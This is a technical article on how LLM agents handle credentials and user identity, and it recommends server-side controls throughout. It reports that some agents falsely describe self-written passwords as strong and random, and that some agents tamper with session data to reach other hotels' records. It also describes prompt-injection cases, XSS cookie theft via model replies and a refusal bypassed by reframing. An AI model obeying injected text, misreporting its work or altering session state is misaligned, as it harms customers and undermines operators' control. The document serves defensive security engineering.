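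Signed tokens can fail in the same way. A poorly written backend may decode a JSON Web Token, find a plausible issuer, a customer number and a future expiry date, and accept the token without checking its signature. A model can write all of those claims and put any characters where the signature belongs, so the backend has to verify the signature before it uses any claim.

### Keys remembered from training data

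A string that a model seems to have made up may be someone's real key. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) explains that developers often publish keys by accident in public code, and that a model trained on that code learns to predict the characters of a key just as it predicts any other text. The model is more likely to reproduce a key that appears several times in its training data.

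Training data does contain real credentials. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) reports that a scan of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that AI companies use for training, found about 12,000 keys and passwords that still worked. The scan doesn't show how often a model repeats one of them.

A key the model memorized would pass even a careful lookup, because a real issuer created it. It would identify the account of whoever leaked it, which is unrelated to the customer in the chat. Only the key's owner or issuer can fix this, by revoking the key.

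### Letting the model call a proper generator

Many assistants can run code, and one line of code can produce a strong random password, so perhaps the model only needs to use the right tool. Readers suggested this within hours when Schneier on Security's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026) reported Irregular's results. Gu and colleagues support part of the idea with their finding that powerful models could turn random numbers supplied from outside into samples from a required distribution, even though the same models were bad at producing randomness themselves.

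The tool helps only when the model calls it. Irregular tried several coding agents, all of which could run commands:

- Claude Code with Opus 4.5 typically wrote the password itself.
- With Opus 4.6 it typically called a secure generator when asked to "generate" a password, but changing the word to "suggest" was enough to make it write its own. Gemini-CLI behaved similarly.
- Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes used a secure generator, and in several other runs wrote the password without any tool, describing it in its reasoning as strong and random.

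The wording of larger tasks also mattered. When asked to set up a "secure" database server, some agents often used a properly generated password, but without that word they could write one themselves. The developer might not have mentioned passwords in either request. Irregular reported these as observations, without success rates, and newer models may call the generator more reliably. A product can avoid depending on the wording or the model by having ordinary code generate the secret every time.

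Suppose the shop's assistant always calls a random generator to make passwords. Customer 1042 writes that they are customer 1043 and have forgotten their password. The model fetches 256 random bits, the backend sets them as the password for account 1043, and customer 1042 reads the password in the chat. Customer 1042 can now log in to customer 1043's account, even though nobody could have guessed the password.

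The generator made the password unpredictable but fixed nothing else. Nobody checked the customer before the password was generated, and nothing ties it to the right person. Unless the backend adds an expiry and a way to revoke it, the password keeps working until someone changes it. A reader of Schneier on Security pointed out that attackers can use prompt injection to steal a secret in the model's context, and that even an agent that never sees the secret can still be a confused deputy.

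A model can safely write the program that issues secrets, as long as that program calls a secure generator each time it runs. The model then never generates or receives a secret, and developers can review the code before it goes live.

### Issuing the secret on the server

In the shop, the assistant should be able to start a password reset without creating any part of the credential. The tool needs only the email address that the customer typed:

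```
def start_password_reset(email):
    account = find_account(email)
    if account:
        code = secrets.token_urlsafe(32)
        save(hash(code), account.id, purpose="reset",
             expires=now() + TEN_MINUTES, used=False)
        send_to_contact_on_file(account, code)
    return "If that account exists, a message is on its way."
```

The standard Python function call `secrets.token_urlsafe(32)` takes 32 random bytes (256 bits) from the operating system's secure generator. An organization that must follow NIST's rules would use an approved generator instead. The backend saves only a hash of the code, a scrambled form from which nobody can practically recover a random value this long, so a leaked copy of the table would not reveal working codes.

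The email address selects an account but does not prove who typed it. If customer 1042 enters customer 1043's address, the code goes to the contact details customer 1043 registered earlier, so customer 1042 never sees it. The shop must not let the chat change those details during a reset. It should also limit how many messages it sends, so nobody can use the assistant to flood a stranger's inbox.

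The customer enters the code on the shop's own reset page, outside the chat. The backend then:

1. hashes the submitted code and looks for the result in its records;
2. refuses the code if it finds no record, or if the record is for another purpose, has expired or shows that someone has already used the code;
3. marks the record as used before it changes anything;
4. lets the customer choose a new password for the account named in the record, and ends that account's existing sessions.

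If customer 1043 reports a message they didn't ask for, the shop can revoke the code by deleting its record. The assistant can tell the customer to look for a message but can't reveal the code, because the reply it receives doesn't contain the code and is the same whether or not the account exists.

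## Real tokens that pass through the model

During the shop's password reset, the customer types the code into a separate page, so the assistant never handles it. Many products instead give the model a real security token to copy into its tool calls. A real token has none of the weaknesses of a made-up password, but the model can reveal it or attach it to the wrong request.

### How secrets reach the context

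Suppose the login service gives the shop's host an access token for customer 1042. The developer puts it in the prompt and adds an `access_token` argument to each tool so the model can copy the token into its tool calls. An API key, a long-lived secret that identifies a program to a service, can pass through the model in the same way, and users sometimes paste their own keys into a chat. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) compares this with a conventional application, which keeps a secret in a secrets manager and a few trusted processes. In an agent, many more components can copy whatever enters the context.

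A customer may type a one-time code into the chat because the assistant asked for it. An assistant that reads the customer's email can also find codes there. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists one-time codes and session tokens among the credentials that agents have to manage.

Some developers put a passphrase in the system prompt and tell the assistant to unlock staff discounts for anyone who types it. The passphrase is then in the context of every conversation, including those with ordinary customers. All staff share it, so it can't identify which of them is using it.

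Other secrets reach the model by accident. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Zhang, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. It used code analysis and test runs with fake credentials. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities it found. Programmers often print values while debugging, and in an ordinary program the output goes to a screen or a log file. But agent frameworks feed such output back into the model's context, so a line that prints a key also sends the key to the model.

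### Disclosure, the wrong service and replay

Once a token is in the context, the model can disclose it in a reply, an email or a web search, by mistake or because of prompt injection. The token may also remain in chat transcripts and logs. A rule in the prompt against revealing it is no more reliable than the rule against refunding strangers' orders.

The model can also send a token to the wrong service. If the shop's assistant has one tool for payments and another for an outside courier, it can put a payment token in a courier request. The `aud` claim only partly helps. The courier's software should reject the token, but anyone who finds it in the courier's logs can present it to the payment service, which is its intended audience.

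Presenting a copied credential is called replay. It works because most access tokens are bearer tokens, which any holder can use. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that neither bearer tokens nor fixed API keys prove who is presenting them. An early expiry leaves less time for replay. A one-time code stops working after its first use, but someone who reads it in the chat may use it before the customer does.

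### Substituting another customer's token

Replay becomes substitution when the copied token belongs to someone other than the customer being helped. Suppose customer 1043 pasted an access token into a support ticket, and the assistant reads that ticket while helping customer 1042. The model copies the token into a refund request for order 7781. The payment service verifies the signature, reads customer 1043 in the `sub` claim, finds that this customer owns the order, and issues the refund.

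The signature check covers only the token, not the conversation that the request came from, so it gives these results in customer 1042's chat:

| Token in the request | Signature check |
|---|---|
| Customer 1042's own token | Passes |
| The same token with `sub` changed to 1043 | Fails |
| A genuine token for customer 1043 | Passes |

The host could detect the swap by comparing the token's `sub` claim with the customer in the session. But a host that can make this comparison already has the customer's identity, so it can attach the right token itself and ignore the model's copy.

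One-time codes allow the same swap. Customer 1042 could give the assistant a genuine code from their own phone along with customer 1043's account number. A backend that checks only whether the code is valid would open customer 1043's account. The shop's password reset avoids this by using the account stored in its record of the code.

### A session cookie stolen through a chat reply

Attackers can sometimes steal a token that the model has never received. In 2026, Quarkslab described a red-team exercise, an authorized attack on a customer's live system, in which its team started with a low-privileged account and took over an administrator's. For confidentiality, Quarkslab demonstrated the flaws on its own mock medical assistant. The application kept each user's session in a JSON Web Token, which the browser stored as a cookie.

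The chat page displayed the model's replies as web content. The team got the model to include a script in a reply, and the browser ran it. The script could read the session cookie, but at first it ran only in the team's conversation. The team then found that any logged-in user could open any conversation by its address. If an administrator followed a link to that conversation, the script would run in the administrator's browser and send the administrator's cookie to the attacker.

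Three checks were missing:

| What the application did | Missing check |
|---|---|
| Displayed the model's reply as web content | Output encoding, which makes the browser show code as plain text, backed by a content security policy that restricts which scripts can run |
| Let scripts read the session cookie | The `HttpOnly` setting, which keeps a cookie away from scripts |
| Gave any logged-in user any conversation | A check on the server that the requester owns the conversation |

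Quarkslab considers output handling the most important fix and advises developers to validate and encode every reply from the model. `HttpOnly` would have protected the cookie, but a script running in the administrator's page could still have sent requests.

The team also found that the page loaded images from any address in a reply. An address can carry data, so an attacker could use one to send out a summary of a patient's records. An attacker could send out a token from the model's context the same way, without any script.

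### Keeping the token in the host

The shop can avoid most of these problems by keeping the token out of the model's context. A refund would then work like this:

1. At login, the host stores customer 1042's access token on the server, with the session.
2. The host gives the model a refund tool that has no argument for a credential or a customer number.
3. The model writes `refund_order(order_id=7781)`.
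4. The host checks the call, including whether customer 1042 may refund this order.
5. If the call passes, the host finds the token through the session, attaches it to the request and sends it to the payment service. The service's address comes from the host's configuration, because a model that could choose the address could choose who receives the token.
6. The host returns only the fields the model needs, such as the refund's status. An error message that repeats the request's headers would otherwise put the token back into the context.

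Sometimes the model has to choose between credentials, for instance when a customer has connected two mailboxes. The host can give the model a label for each, such as `work_mail`, and withhold the tokens. The label must not itself work as a credential. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* addresses the same risk with handles, which are identifiers, such as a shopping cart number, that a server issues and later receives back as a tool argument. Servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication, and should store each handle under a user ID taken from a verified token. If the shop's host searches only customer 1042's connections for a label, it won't find one that belongs to customer 1043.

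*CapSeal* (2026) develops this idea into a general design in which the agent never receives a credential in readable form. Companies already use secret managers that let a program use a key without seeing it, but these are designed for programs whose own logic can be trusted. A prompt could steer an agent into doing anything the key allows, even if the agent never reads the key. *CapSeal* therefore ties each permission to a session and performs the action through components that enforce limits on the request.

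Other secrets need different fixes. Customers can enter one-time codes outside the chat, and staff can log in so that the host reads their role from the session instead of checking a passphrase. Any API key that a user has pasted into the chat needs revoking, because deleting the message may leave copies elsewhere. An assistant that reads email will still see codes in the messages.

### A delegated token for one refund

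The host still has to decide which token to attach. The customer's login token may give access to their whole account, while the assistant's own account covers every customer's orders. OAuth, the common standard for letting an application act for a user without the user's password, has an extension for this. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can trade one security token for another that suits a particular service.

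The request can name two parties. The subject is the party on whose behalf the program is acting, and the actor is the party doing the acting. For the refund, the host sends the authorization server, which is OAuth's name for the issuer, four main things:

- customer 1042's access token, as the subject token;
- a token identifying the assistant, as the actor token;
- the audience, which is the payment service;
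- the scope, meaning the kind of action the new token should permit.

The server validates both tokens, decides whether to allow the exchange and issues a signed token with claims like these:

```
{"iss":   "login.shop.example",
 "sub":   "1042",
 "act":   {"sub": "shop-assistant"},
 "aud":   "payments",
 "scope": "refund:create",
 "iat":   1796481000,
 "exp":   1796481060}
```

The `iat` claim gives the time of issue, 2:30 p.m. UTC on December 5, 2026, and the token expires a minute later. The payment service can now identify the customer from the `sub` claim instead of the tool's arguments, so it refuses to refund order 7781.

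The `act` claim makes this delegation rather than impersonation. Without it, the payment service could not tell the assistant from the customer. With it, the service can set a lower refund limit for the assistant and record who did what. If the assistant passes the job to a sub-agent, another exchange can put the sub-agent in `act` and nest the assistant inside it. The nested entries serve only as a history, and Jones and colleagues require services to base access decisions on the top-level claims and the current actor alone.

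A token issued for two services with two scopes permits all four combinations. If it covers orders and payments, with permission to read and refund, it also allows refunds through the order service if that service supports them. The authorization server should authenticate the program requesting the exchange, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for other tokens. The server can also check for a `may_act` claim in the customer's token, which names a party that may act for the customer.

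The exchange does not tie the new token's lifetime to the old one's. If customer 1042 logs out ten seconds after the exchange, the refund token may work for another 50 seconds. This is why a short lifetime matters, unless the shop builds its own way to pass on revocations.

### Binding a token to its sender

The refund token is still a bearer token, so a thief could use it for up to a minute. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes a way to make a token usable only by its intended sender.

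The host generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the host sends the token and a proof signed with the private key. The proof covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The payment service checks that the proof's key matches the fingerprint, and it can refuse a proof whose identifier it has already received. Someone who copies the token from a transcript can't produce a new proof without the private key.

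Binding a token to a key doesn't stop the host from sending the wrong customer's token. The same host serves both customers, so it may well use the same key for both tokens. If it attached customer 1043's token to customer 1042's request, it would sign a valid proof and the payment service would accept it. So the host still has to use the session to choose the token. The private key also has to stay out of the model's reach, and the host must not sign whatever request the model writes.

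### MCP's rules for tokens

The current MCP specification, dated July 28, 2026, includes several of these protections. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so a server can comply with MCP and authenticate nobody. Servers that support authorization over the web should follow these rules:

- The client names the server it wants to use when it asks for a token, so the issuer can restrict the token to that server.
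- The client sends the token in a header with every request, and never in the query string of an address.
- The server accepts only tokens issued for it.
- The server does not pass the client's token on to another service.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server that calls another service to use a separate token from that service's own authorization server.

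If the shop's MCP server forwarded the client's payment tokens without checking them, the payment service might treat them as already checked, and the requests could appear in its logs under the wrong program. Someone with a stolen token could also use the MCP server as a relay. Model Context Protocol gives reasons of this kind for banning the practice, though forwarding would be simpler and developers may see no harm in it because the user did authorize something.

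Model Context Protocol also requires servers that use one fixed identity to connect all their clients to an outside service to obtain the user's consent again for each new client. The outside service may record the user's approval of that identity in a cookie and skip the consent question when an attacker's client requests access. The attacker then gets access without the user's approval, much as a later caller can benefit from the stored approvals that Huang and colleagues found.

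According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the authorization server establishes who someone is and what they were granted, while the MCP server decides whether the token is valid there and whether its policy allows the call. The message format still allows a developer to add an `api_key` argument to a tool and put a secret back into the context.

Many servers don't follow the rules. Zhou and colleagues measured 7,973 live MCP servers in 2026, and over 40% offered tools with no authentication, according to *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026). Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

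### What a hijacked agent can still do

Dantuluri and Sundi ask what would still be missing if developers implemented the standards correctly. They assume an attacker who controls everything the model writes and can steal a credential from an agent or tool, but can't break cryptography or take over the login and enforcement services. They consider four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains more permissions than its task needs, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority.

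They set five goals for a system under these conditions, derive eight requirements from those goals, and rate nine standards against the requirements. The table groups the most relevant ratings by goal, with the last goal split in two. OpenID Connect is a login protocol built on OAuth, SPIFFE gives programs cryptographic identities, and mutual TLS requires both ends of a connection to prove their identities. Macaroons and Biscuit are tokens whose permissions any holder can narrow but nobody can widen.

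| Goal | Standards that can meet it | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| A hijacked agent can't exceed its delegated authority | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit | MCP |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | Macaroons, Biscuit | OAuth 2.1, token exchange |
| A stolen credential doesn't work for another program | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Macaroons, Biscuit, MCP |
| Operators can promptly revoke a compromised agent's authority | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, macaroons, Biscuit |
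| Every privileged action has a traceable chain of delegation | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, MCP |
| The system keeps a complete audit record of those actions | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, Biscuit, MCP |

The two researchers based these ratings on their own reading of the specifications, and they invite readers to challenge them. The paper's tables are inconsistent about MCP's support for key rotation, revocation and audit. The top row should also be read with care, because no listed standard requires a product to make access decisions outside the model. A shop could use OAuth correctly and still let the model decide which refunds to allow.

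The main gap is in combining the standards. No standard profile gives the receiving agent, at each handover, a token that is narrower than the last, works only for that agent, expires soon and is checked outside the model. Dantuluri and Sundi also found that three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the eight requirements by default. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two. Mellafe Zuvic had reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph in an earlier audit.

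They then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. It checks every tool call, and at each handover it issues a narrower token tied to the receiving agent. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 available actions with a broad bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is too short a delay to justify leaving the broker out.

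The security results mainly show that the code works. If it does, an agent whose token covers only its task can reach only that task. The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, as any correct signature check would. It accepted a stolen token when the attacker could also present the victim's program identity, which the researchers report as a limit of the design. They have not tested the broker with a live model or inside the frameworks, and they work for VotalAI, which sells a related product.

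### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is working on guidance for organizations that want to apply existing standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. The standards under consideration include MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE. The initial project would cover agents inside organizations, so it would leave out many public assistants like the shop's.

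The proposal consists mostly of questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to handle delegation from a user. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to the conference programme for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk scheduled for November. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (where "SI" stands for "super intelligence"), offers a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. The planned practice guide has not appeared there.

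The responses also informed NIST's blog post, which recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates them. NIST criticizes the common practice of giving an agent a person's login, because nobody can then tell which of them acted. It thinks today's standards allow short-lived tokens with a narrow scope and a fixed audience, and that DPoP can reduce token theft. Consumer products are harder, because a company may be unable to tell a customer's agent from the customer. NIST also warns that an agent can request a password through MCP's feature for asking the user questions, although the protocol advises against using it for sensitive information.

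Related work is also at the draft stage. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft, gives recommendations for government agencies and cloud providers. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal, points out that OAuth has an `act` claim but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. Two companies can therefore both use token exchange and still describe the same assistant differently.

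### An unwanted refund with a valid token

Suppose customer 1042 also has order 7790, a coat they intend to keep, and asks the assistant how to wash it. The assistant opens a web page about the coat, and text hidden in the page leads the model to request a refund. The host exchanges tokens correctly. The new token names customer 1042 as the subject and the assistant as the actor. It is for the payment service, permits refunds and has not expired. The host signs a valid proof and the order belongs to the customer, so the payment service makes the refund.

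The token shows that customer 1042 delegated authority to the assistant, but not that they wanted this refund. An unwanted refund would fit Dantuluri and Sundi's definition of a confused deputy, an authorized agent that uses its authority in a way nobody intended. However, they aim only to stop a hijacked agent from exceeding its delegated authority. Their broker stopped the confused deputy in their test, but it can do so only when the unwanted action falls outside the delegated task.

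A narrower token reduces the damage. NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for more detailed permissions, which the shop could use to issue a token for a single order. But if the host takes the order number from the model's tool call, it will obtain a narrow, valid token for refunding the coat. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. The shop can't answer it by having the model add a statement of what the customer wants, because the payment service would then be relying on another model-written credential.

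## When the model fills in who the user is

The most common model-written credential is the user's identity. A tool takes an argument such as `user_id`, `account_id` or `tenant` (one customer organization on a system that several share), and the backend acts on whatever value the model writes. If the tool takes a `role` argument, the model can give the user an administrator's powers by writing `admin`. A shop that keeps its security tokens in the host can still have this problem if its refund tool takes the customer number from the model.

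### How the wrong number gets into the call

The refund tool works most of the time, so the flaw is easy to miss. Customer 1042 asks to return a coat, order 7790. The host has put the customer's number in the context, and the model copies it:

```
refund_order(order_id=7790, customer_id=1042)
```

The payment service finds that the order belongs to customer 1042 and pays. Four other conversations could lead the same model to write this call instead:

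```
refund_order(order_id=7781, customer_id=1043)
```

If customer 1042 claims to be customer 1043, the context contains two numbers for the same person, and the model may use the one in the claim. Microsoft's *LLM Prompt Injection Considerations With Tool Use* (2024), an early warning to developers, gives an example in which a tool searches a user's transactions. The host gives the user's number as 123, and the user adds a remark that it is 456.

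In another case, someone has hidden an instruction in a web page or attachment that the assistant reads. The instruction names order 7781 and customer 1043, and customer 1042 never sees it.

The model can also take the customer number from an earlier turn. Suppose customer 1043 ordered a present for customer 1042, who asks the assistant when it will arrive. The assistant looks up order 7781, and the result includes the buyer's customer number. When customer 1042 later asks to return the present, the model copies both the order number and customer number 1043 from that result. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025), which sorts failed function calls by cause, has a category for values that came from earlier calls or inputs but are wrong for the current call.

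Finally, the model may get the number wrong even when no text has misled it. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) lists incorrect argument values among seven recurring errors in tool calls. So the shop can refund a stranger's order even when the customer has been honest and nobody has attacked the shop.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) measured this kind of error with 72 ordinary questions about five simulated factories and a warehouse. When a user asked about "the bonding station", for example, the model, Qwen3-32B, had to supply the station's identifier. When the tools accepted any text, the model invented an identifier in 31 of the 72 calls (43%), such as `BOND-1` for a station whose identifier was `S4`. When the tools accepted only values from a fixed list, it invented none.

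The shop's model has the customer's number in its context, so it should make such mistakes less often than a model that has to guess. But its mistakes could do more harm, because shops often number their customers in sequence and a wrong number probably belongs to somebody. The identifiers in Chethan's test matched nothing and led to empty results or database errors. A fixed list of valid customers wouldn't help, because 1043 would be on it.

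### A prompt rule that seemed to protect patient records

Quarkslab demonstrated the flaw on its mock medical assistant, FailMed AI. The assistant's tool, `get_patient_medical_history`, took a patient number from the model and returned that patient's records. When Quarkslab logged in as patient 1 and asked for another patient's history by number, the assistant supplied it.

Quarkslab then added a sentence to the system prompt that limited the assistant to the logged-in patient's records. The same request now failed, although the tool had not changed. Quarkslab then gave the assistant a web page about a diabetes study, with a request for patient 2's full history hidden in a comment. The assistant disclosed patient 2's records.

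Quarkslab blames the tool, not the prompt or the model, because the tool fetched the record for any number it received without checking it against the session. A better prompt can only reduce how often the tool receives a wrong number. In August 2026, Google gave developers two more reasons not to rely on a prompt rule for security: a later edit to the prompt can change the rule, and a new version of the model may respond to it differently.

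The demonstration used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, and Quarkslab did not report success rates. It therefore doesn't show how often a current model would follow the hidden comment, but the tool has the same flaw whichever model calls it.

Quarkslab suggests that the tool either compare the patient number it receives with the one in the session and refuse if they differ, or take no patient number and read it from the session. With the tool repaired, the hidden comment failed even under the original prompt, which had no rule about other patients.

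### An account number from the client

*As Strong As Your Weakest Parameter*, a report by the security firm Praetorian, describes a similar flaw in a chat assistant for logged-in users. Each request to the assistant carried an `account_id`. The testers tried every value from 1 to 57, each time asking the assistant to summarize its earlier conversations with the user. They sent each request five times because the model's answers varied. The assistant returned summaries of many other users' chats, some with those users' names.

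The number came from the client's request, so it was not a model-written credential. But the same check was missing: the application identified the logged-in user but didn't check whether that user owned the account in the request.

The developers had concentrated their defences on the prompt, with a filter that scanned messages for attacks and a system prompt that instructed the model to protect sensitive information. The assistant declined direct requests for the conversation history but answered when the testers presented the request as an analysis. A stricter filter could not have replaced the ownership check, because users may reasonably ask for summaries of their own conversations, and the wording of such a request doesn't show whose account number came with it.

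### Taking the customer from the session

The shop's original refund tool contains a check that looks sensible:

```
# Before: the model supplies both numbers
def refund_order(order_id, customer_id):
    order = db.one("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s", order_id)
    if order is None or order.customer_id != customer_id:
        return "Order not found."
    return payments.refund(order)
```

The check compares the order's owner with a number that the model wrote. If the model took 7781 and 1043 from the same place, they will match. The repaired version takes the customer from the session:

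```
# After: the model supplies only the order number
def refund_order(order_id, ctx):
    order = db.one("""SELECT * FROM orders
                      WHERE id = %s AND customer_id = %s""",
                   order_id, ctx.customer_id)
    if order is None:
        return "Order not found."
    return payments.refund(order)
```

The host fills in `ctx` from the session and leaves it out of the tool's description, so the model gets a function with one argument. If the model writes 7781 in customer 1042's chat, the query finds no order, regardless of why the model wrote that number. If a call still includes a `customer_id`, the host should reject it.

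Microsoft recommended the same separation in 2024. Its corrected code removes `user_id` from the fields that the model fills in, and the function reads it from the host's own data. The model can still read the ID in the prompt, but that does no harm here because the model can't pass a different one to the function.

Microsoft also explained that the damage depends on how the assistant logs in to other services. If it uses the customer's authority, for example through a delegated token, the service can refuse requests for other people's data. If the assistant uses its own account and the model fills in the user number, an attacker could go through the numbers one by one and collect everyone's data. Microsoft told developers with that combination to act immediately.

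### The model still chooses the order

In Microsoft's example, removing the user number is enough, because a search of "my transactions" needs no other identifier. The same is true of a patient's own medical history. A refund is different, because the customer has to say which order they mean and the model has to pass that on. A developer could hide the customer number and still leave the flaw in place:

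```
# Still wrong: the session number reaches only the log
def refund_order(order_id, ctx):
    order = db.one("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s", order_id)
    log(ctx.customer_id, order_id)
    return payments.refund(order)
```

The model can't claim to be customer 1043 any more, but it can still refund customer 1043's order by writing the order number, 7781. Security engineers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, in which the program accepts an identifier without checking whether the user may access the object it identifies. Phoenix argues in *How to Make Tool Calling Safe, Secure and With Guard Rails* that agents make the flaw more dangerous because they pick up other customers' identifiers from documents and earlier messages, which a person typing commands would rarely know.

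Every identifier the model supplies needs this check. If a tool takes an order and a delivery address, both must belong to the customer. Otherwise customer 1042 could learn a stranger's address by sending a parcel there and reading the confirmation.

Phoenix recommends putting the owner in the database query, as the repaired refund tool does, instead of fetching the row and checking the owner afterwards. A developer can forget that check, and a separate "access denied" message reveals that the order exists. With the owner in the query, customer 1042 gets the same reply for a stranger's order as for an order number that doesn't exist.

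The check would still let the model refund the wrong order if that order belonged to customer 1042. Rules about amounts and destinations need separate checks outside the model.

### Row rules in the database

A shop with dozens of tools has many queries, and one of them may lack the condition on the owner. Some databases can add the condition themselves, a feature known as row-level security. In PostgreSQL, a rule for the orders table could look like this:

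```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
```

The host sets `app.customer_id` from the session at the start of each transaction. A row-level security policy then ensures that even a query for all orders returns only that customer's orders. The assistant should connect with an ordinary database account, because PostgreSQL normally exempts the table's owner and administrators from these policies. The model must not be able to run its own SQL on this connection, since it could change `app.customer_id`.

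A rule on one table doesn't protect the tables that a query joins to it. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) describe an example from the hotel management system their company runs. The hotels share a guest registry, and in the worst case 15.72% of the links between two tables led to a record from another hotel. A query limited to one hotel's bookings could therefore have returned guest details that a different hotel had entered, so each table needs its own rule.

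Reused connections are another risk. Servers often keep database connections open and pass them from one request to the next. If a connection still carries customer 1043's number when it serves customer 1042, the database will apply the rule for the wrong customer. Baig and colleagues avoided this by opening a new connection for each request, which took about 0.64 seconds over their network. They now think it would be better to reuse connections and reset the identity each time. PostgreSQL can do this reset automatically by limiting the identity setting to one transaction.

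A query with no user identity should return no rows. When a user in the hotel system does not have permission for any hotel, the software adds an always-false condition to the query. Without that condition, the query would return every hotel's data.

### How frameworks hide an argument

Most current agent frameworks can give a tool values that the model neither sees nor writes. The details vary:

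- LangChain recommends the `context` attached to its hidden `runtime` parameter for user IDs, because that data stays fixed during a run.
- OpenAI's *Context management* describes a local object for data such as a username or user ID. The company's Agents SDK passes the object to every tool but doesn't send it to the model.
- Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents* distinguishes a tool's arguments, which the model sets, from its Tool Context, which the developer can set.
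- Microsoft's *Runtime Context* describes a similar hidden parameter for Python in its Agent Framework.

Two toolkits for web developers have equivalents. TanStack's *Runtime Context* covers logged-in users and tenants, and Vercel's *AI SDK runtime and tool context* lets the host set separate values for each tool.

Some features look equivalent to a hidden parameter but still give the model a place to put a value. The C# sample in the Japanese edition of Microsoft's page, *ランタイム コンテキスト*, declares the user's ID and tenant as ordinary arguments with descriptions, and separate code fills in the real values before the tool runs. This is safe as long as that code handles every call, but if a developer forgets to attach it to one agent, the tool may use the model's values.

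A feature may also work in only part of a framework. A reply in a LangChain forum thread, *How to use InjectedToolArg in AgentExecutor*, reports that the marker for hidden arguments has no effect in `AgentExecutor`. Developers can check what the model receives by printing the tool-call schema, which should omit a hidden `user_id`. LangChain also generates a full input schema, which still lists the hidden `user_id` but is not the one sent to the model.

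No framework can guarantee that the hidden value is correct. If the host fills it from an unchecked field in the browser's request, the user can still change it even though the model can't, as in the Praetorian case. The host has to take the value from the session or from a token it has verified.

### Staff who act for customers

A refund tool needs the identities of both the support worker and the customer, but the worker's session identifies only the worker. It may seem natural to let the model supply the customer's number while the backend checks that the worker has permission to help that customer.

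Baig and colleagues tested a version of this design. An agent worked for a user who had permission for three hotels but was currently working in one. The researchers ran 373 trials with eight model configurations and compared three versions of the tools. In one set of trials, the user gave an ordinary business reason for wanting another hotel's figures:

| Version of the tool | Trials in which the agent got another hotel's data |
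|---|---|
| Takes a hotel number and checks the user's permission | 26 of 41 |
| The same, with a prompt rule against using other hotels | 0 of 33 |
| Takes no hotel number and uses the one in the session | 12 of 56, all by tampering with the session data |

With the first version, the agents requested another hotel's data in 26 trials, and the tool returned it every time because the user had permission. Many companies would consider that correct, but the tool would return the same data if the request came from text that someone else wrote. When the researchers planted an instruction in a guest's booking note, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it in 9 of 18 trials with this version of the tool.

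No data leaked under the prompt rule, but its test was easier. The researchers tried the rule only on Claude and three GPT-5.6 models, and the GPT-5.6 models had refused these requests even without it. They did not try it on Gemini or the older GPT model, which had followed injected instructions most often. With the argument removed, the tool never accepted a call that named another hotel. The 12 leaks occurred when agents running on Gemini and the older GPT model changed the hotel stored for the session, so the agent must not be able to write to the session data.

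For the shop, this suggests letting the worker choose the customer on the screen, outside the chat. The worker opens customer 1043's case, the host checks that the worker may handle it, and the session then holds both identities. The refund tool checks the order against customer 1043 and records the worker as the person acting. If the model finds another customer's number in a ticket, it can't pass that number to the tool, which has no argument for it.

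Some tasks involve several customers, such as comparing two complaints. For these, Baig and colleagues suggest a tool that lists only the permitted customers, with the server checking the model's choice. This keeps the model within the worker's permissions, but the model can still pick the wrong customer from the list.

### Shared accounts

A family or a small firm may share one login, so the session identifies the account but not the person. The assistant can safely do anything that everyone who shares the login is allowed to do. If someone writes that they are the firm's owner and the model sets `role="owner"`, the backend is again accepting an identity from the model.

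The shop can give each person a login and record which accounts they belong to and what they may do there. The ownership check becomes a membership check:

```
SELECT o.* FROM orders o
JOIN members m ON m.account_id = o.account_id
WHERE o.id = %s AND m.user_id = %s AND m.can_refund
```

The order number comes from the model, the user number from the session, and the permission from the shop's records.

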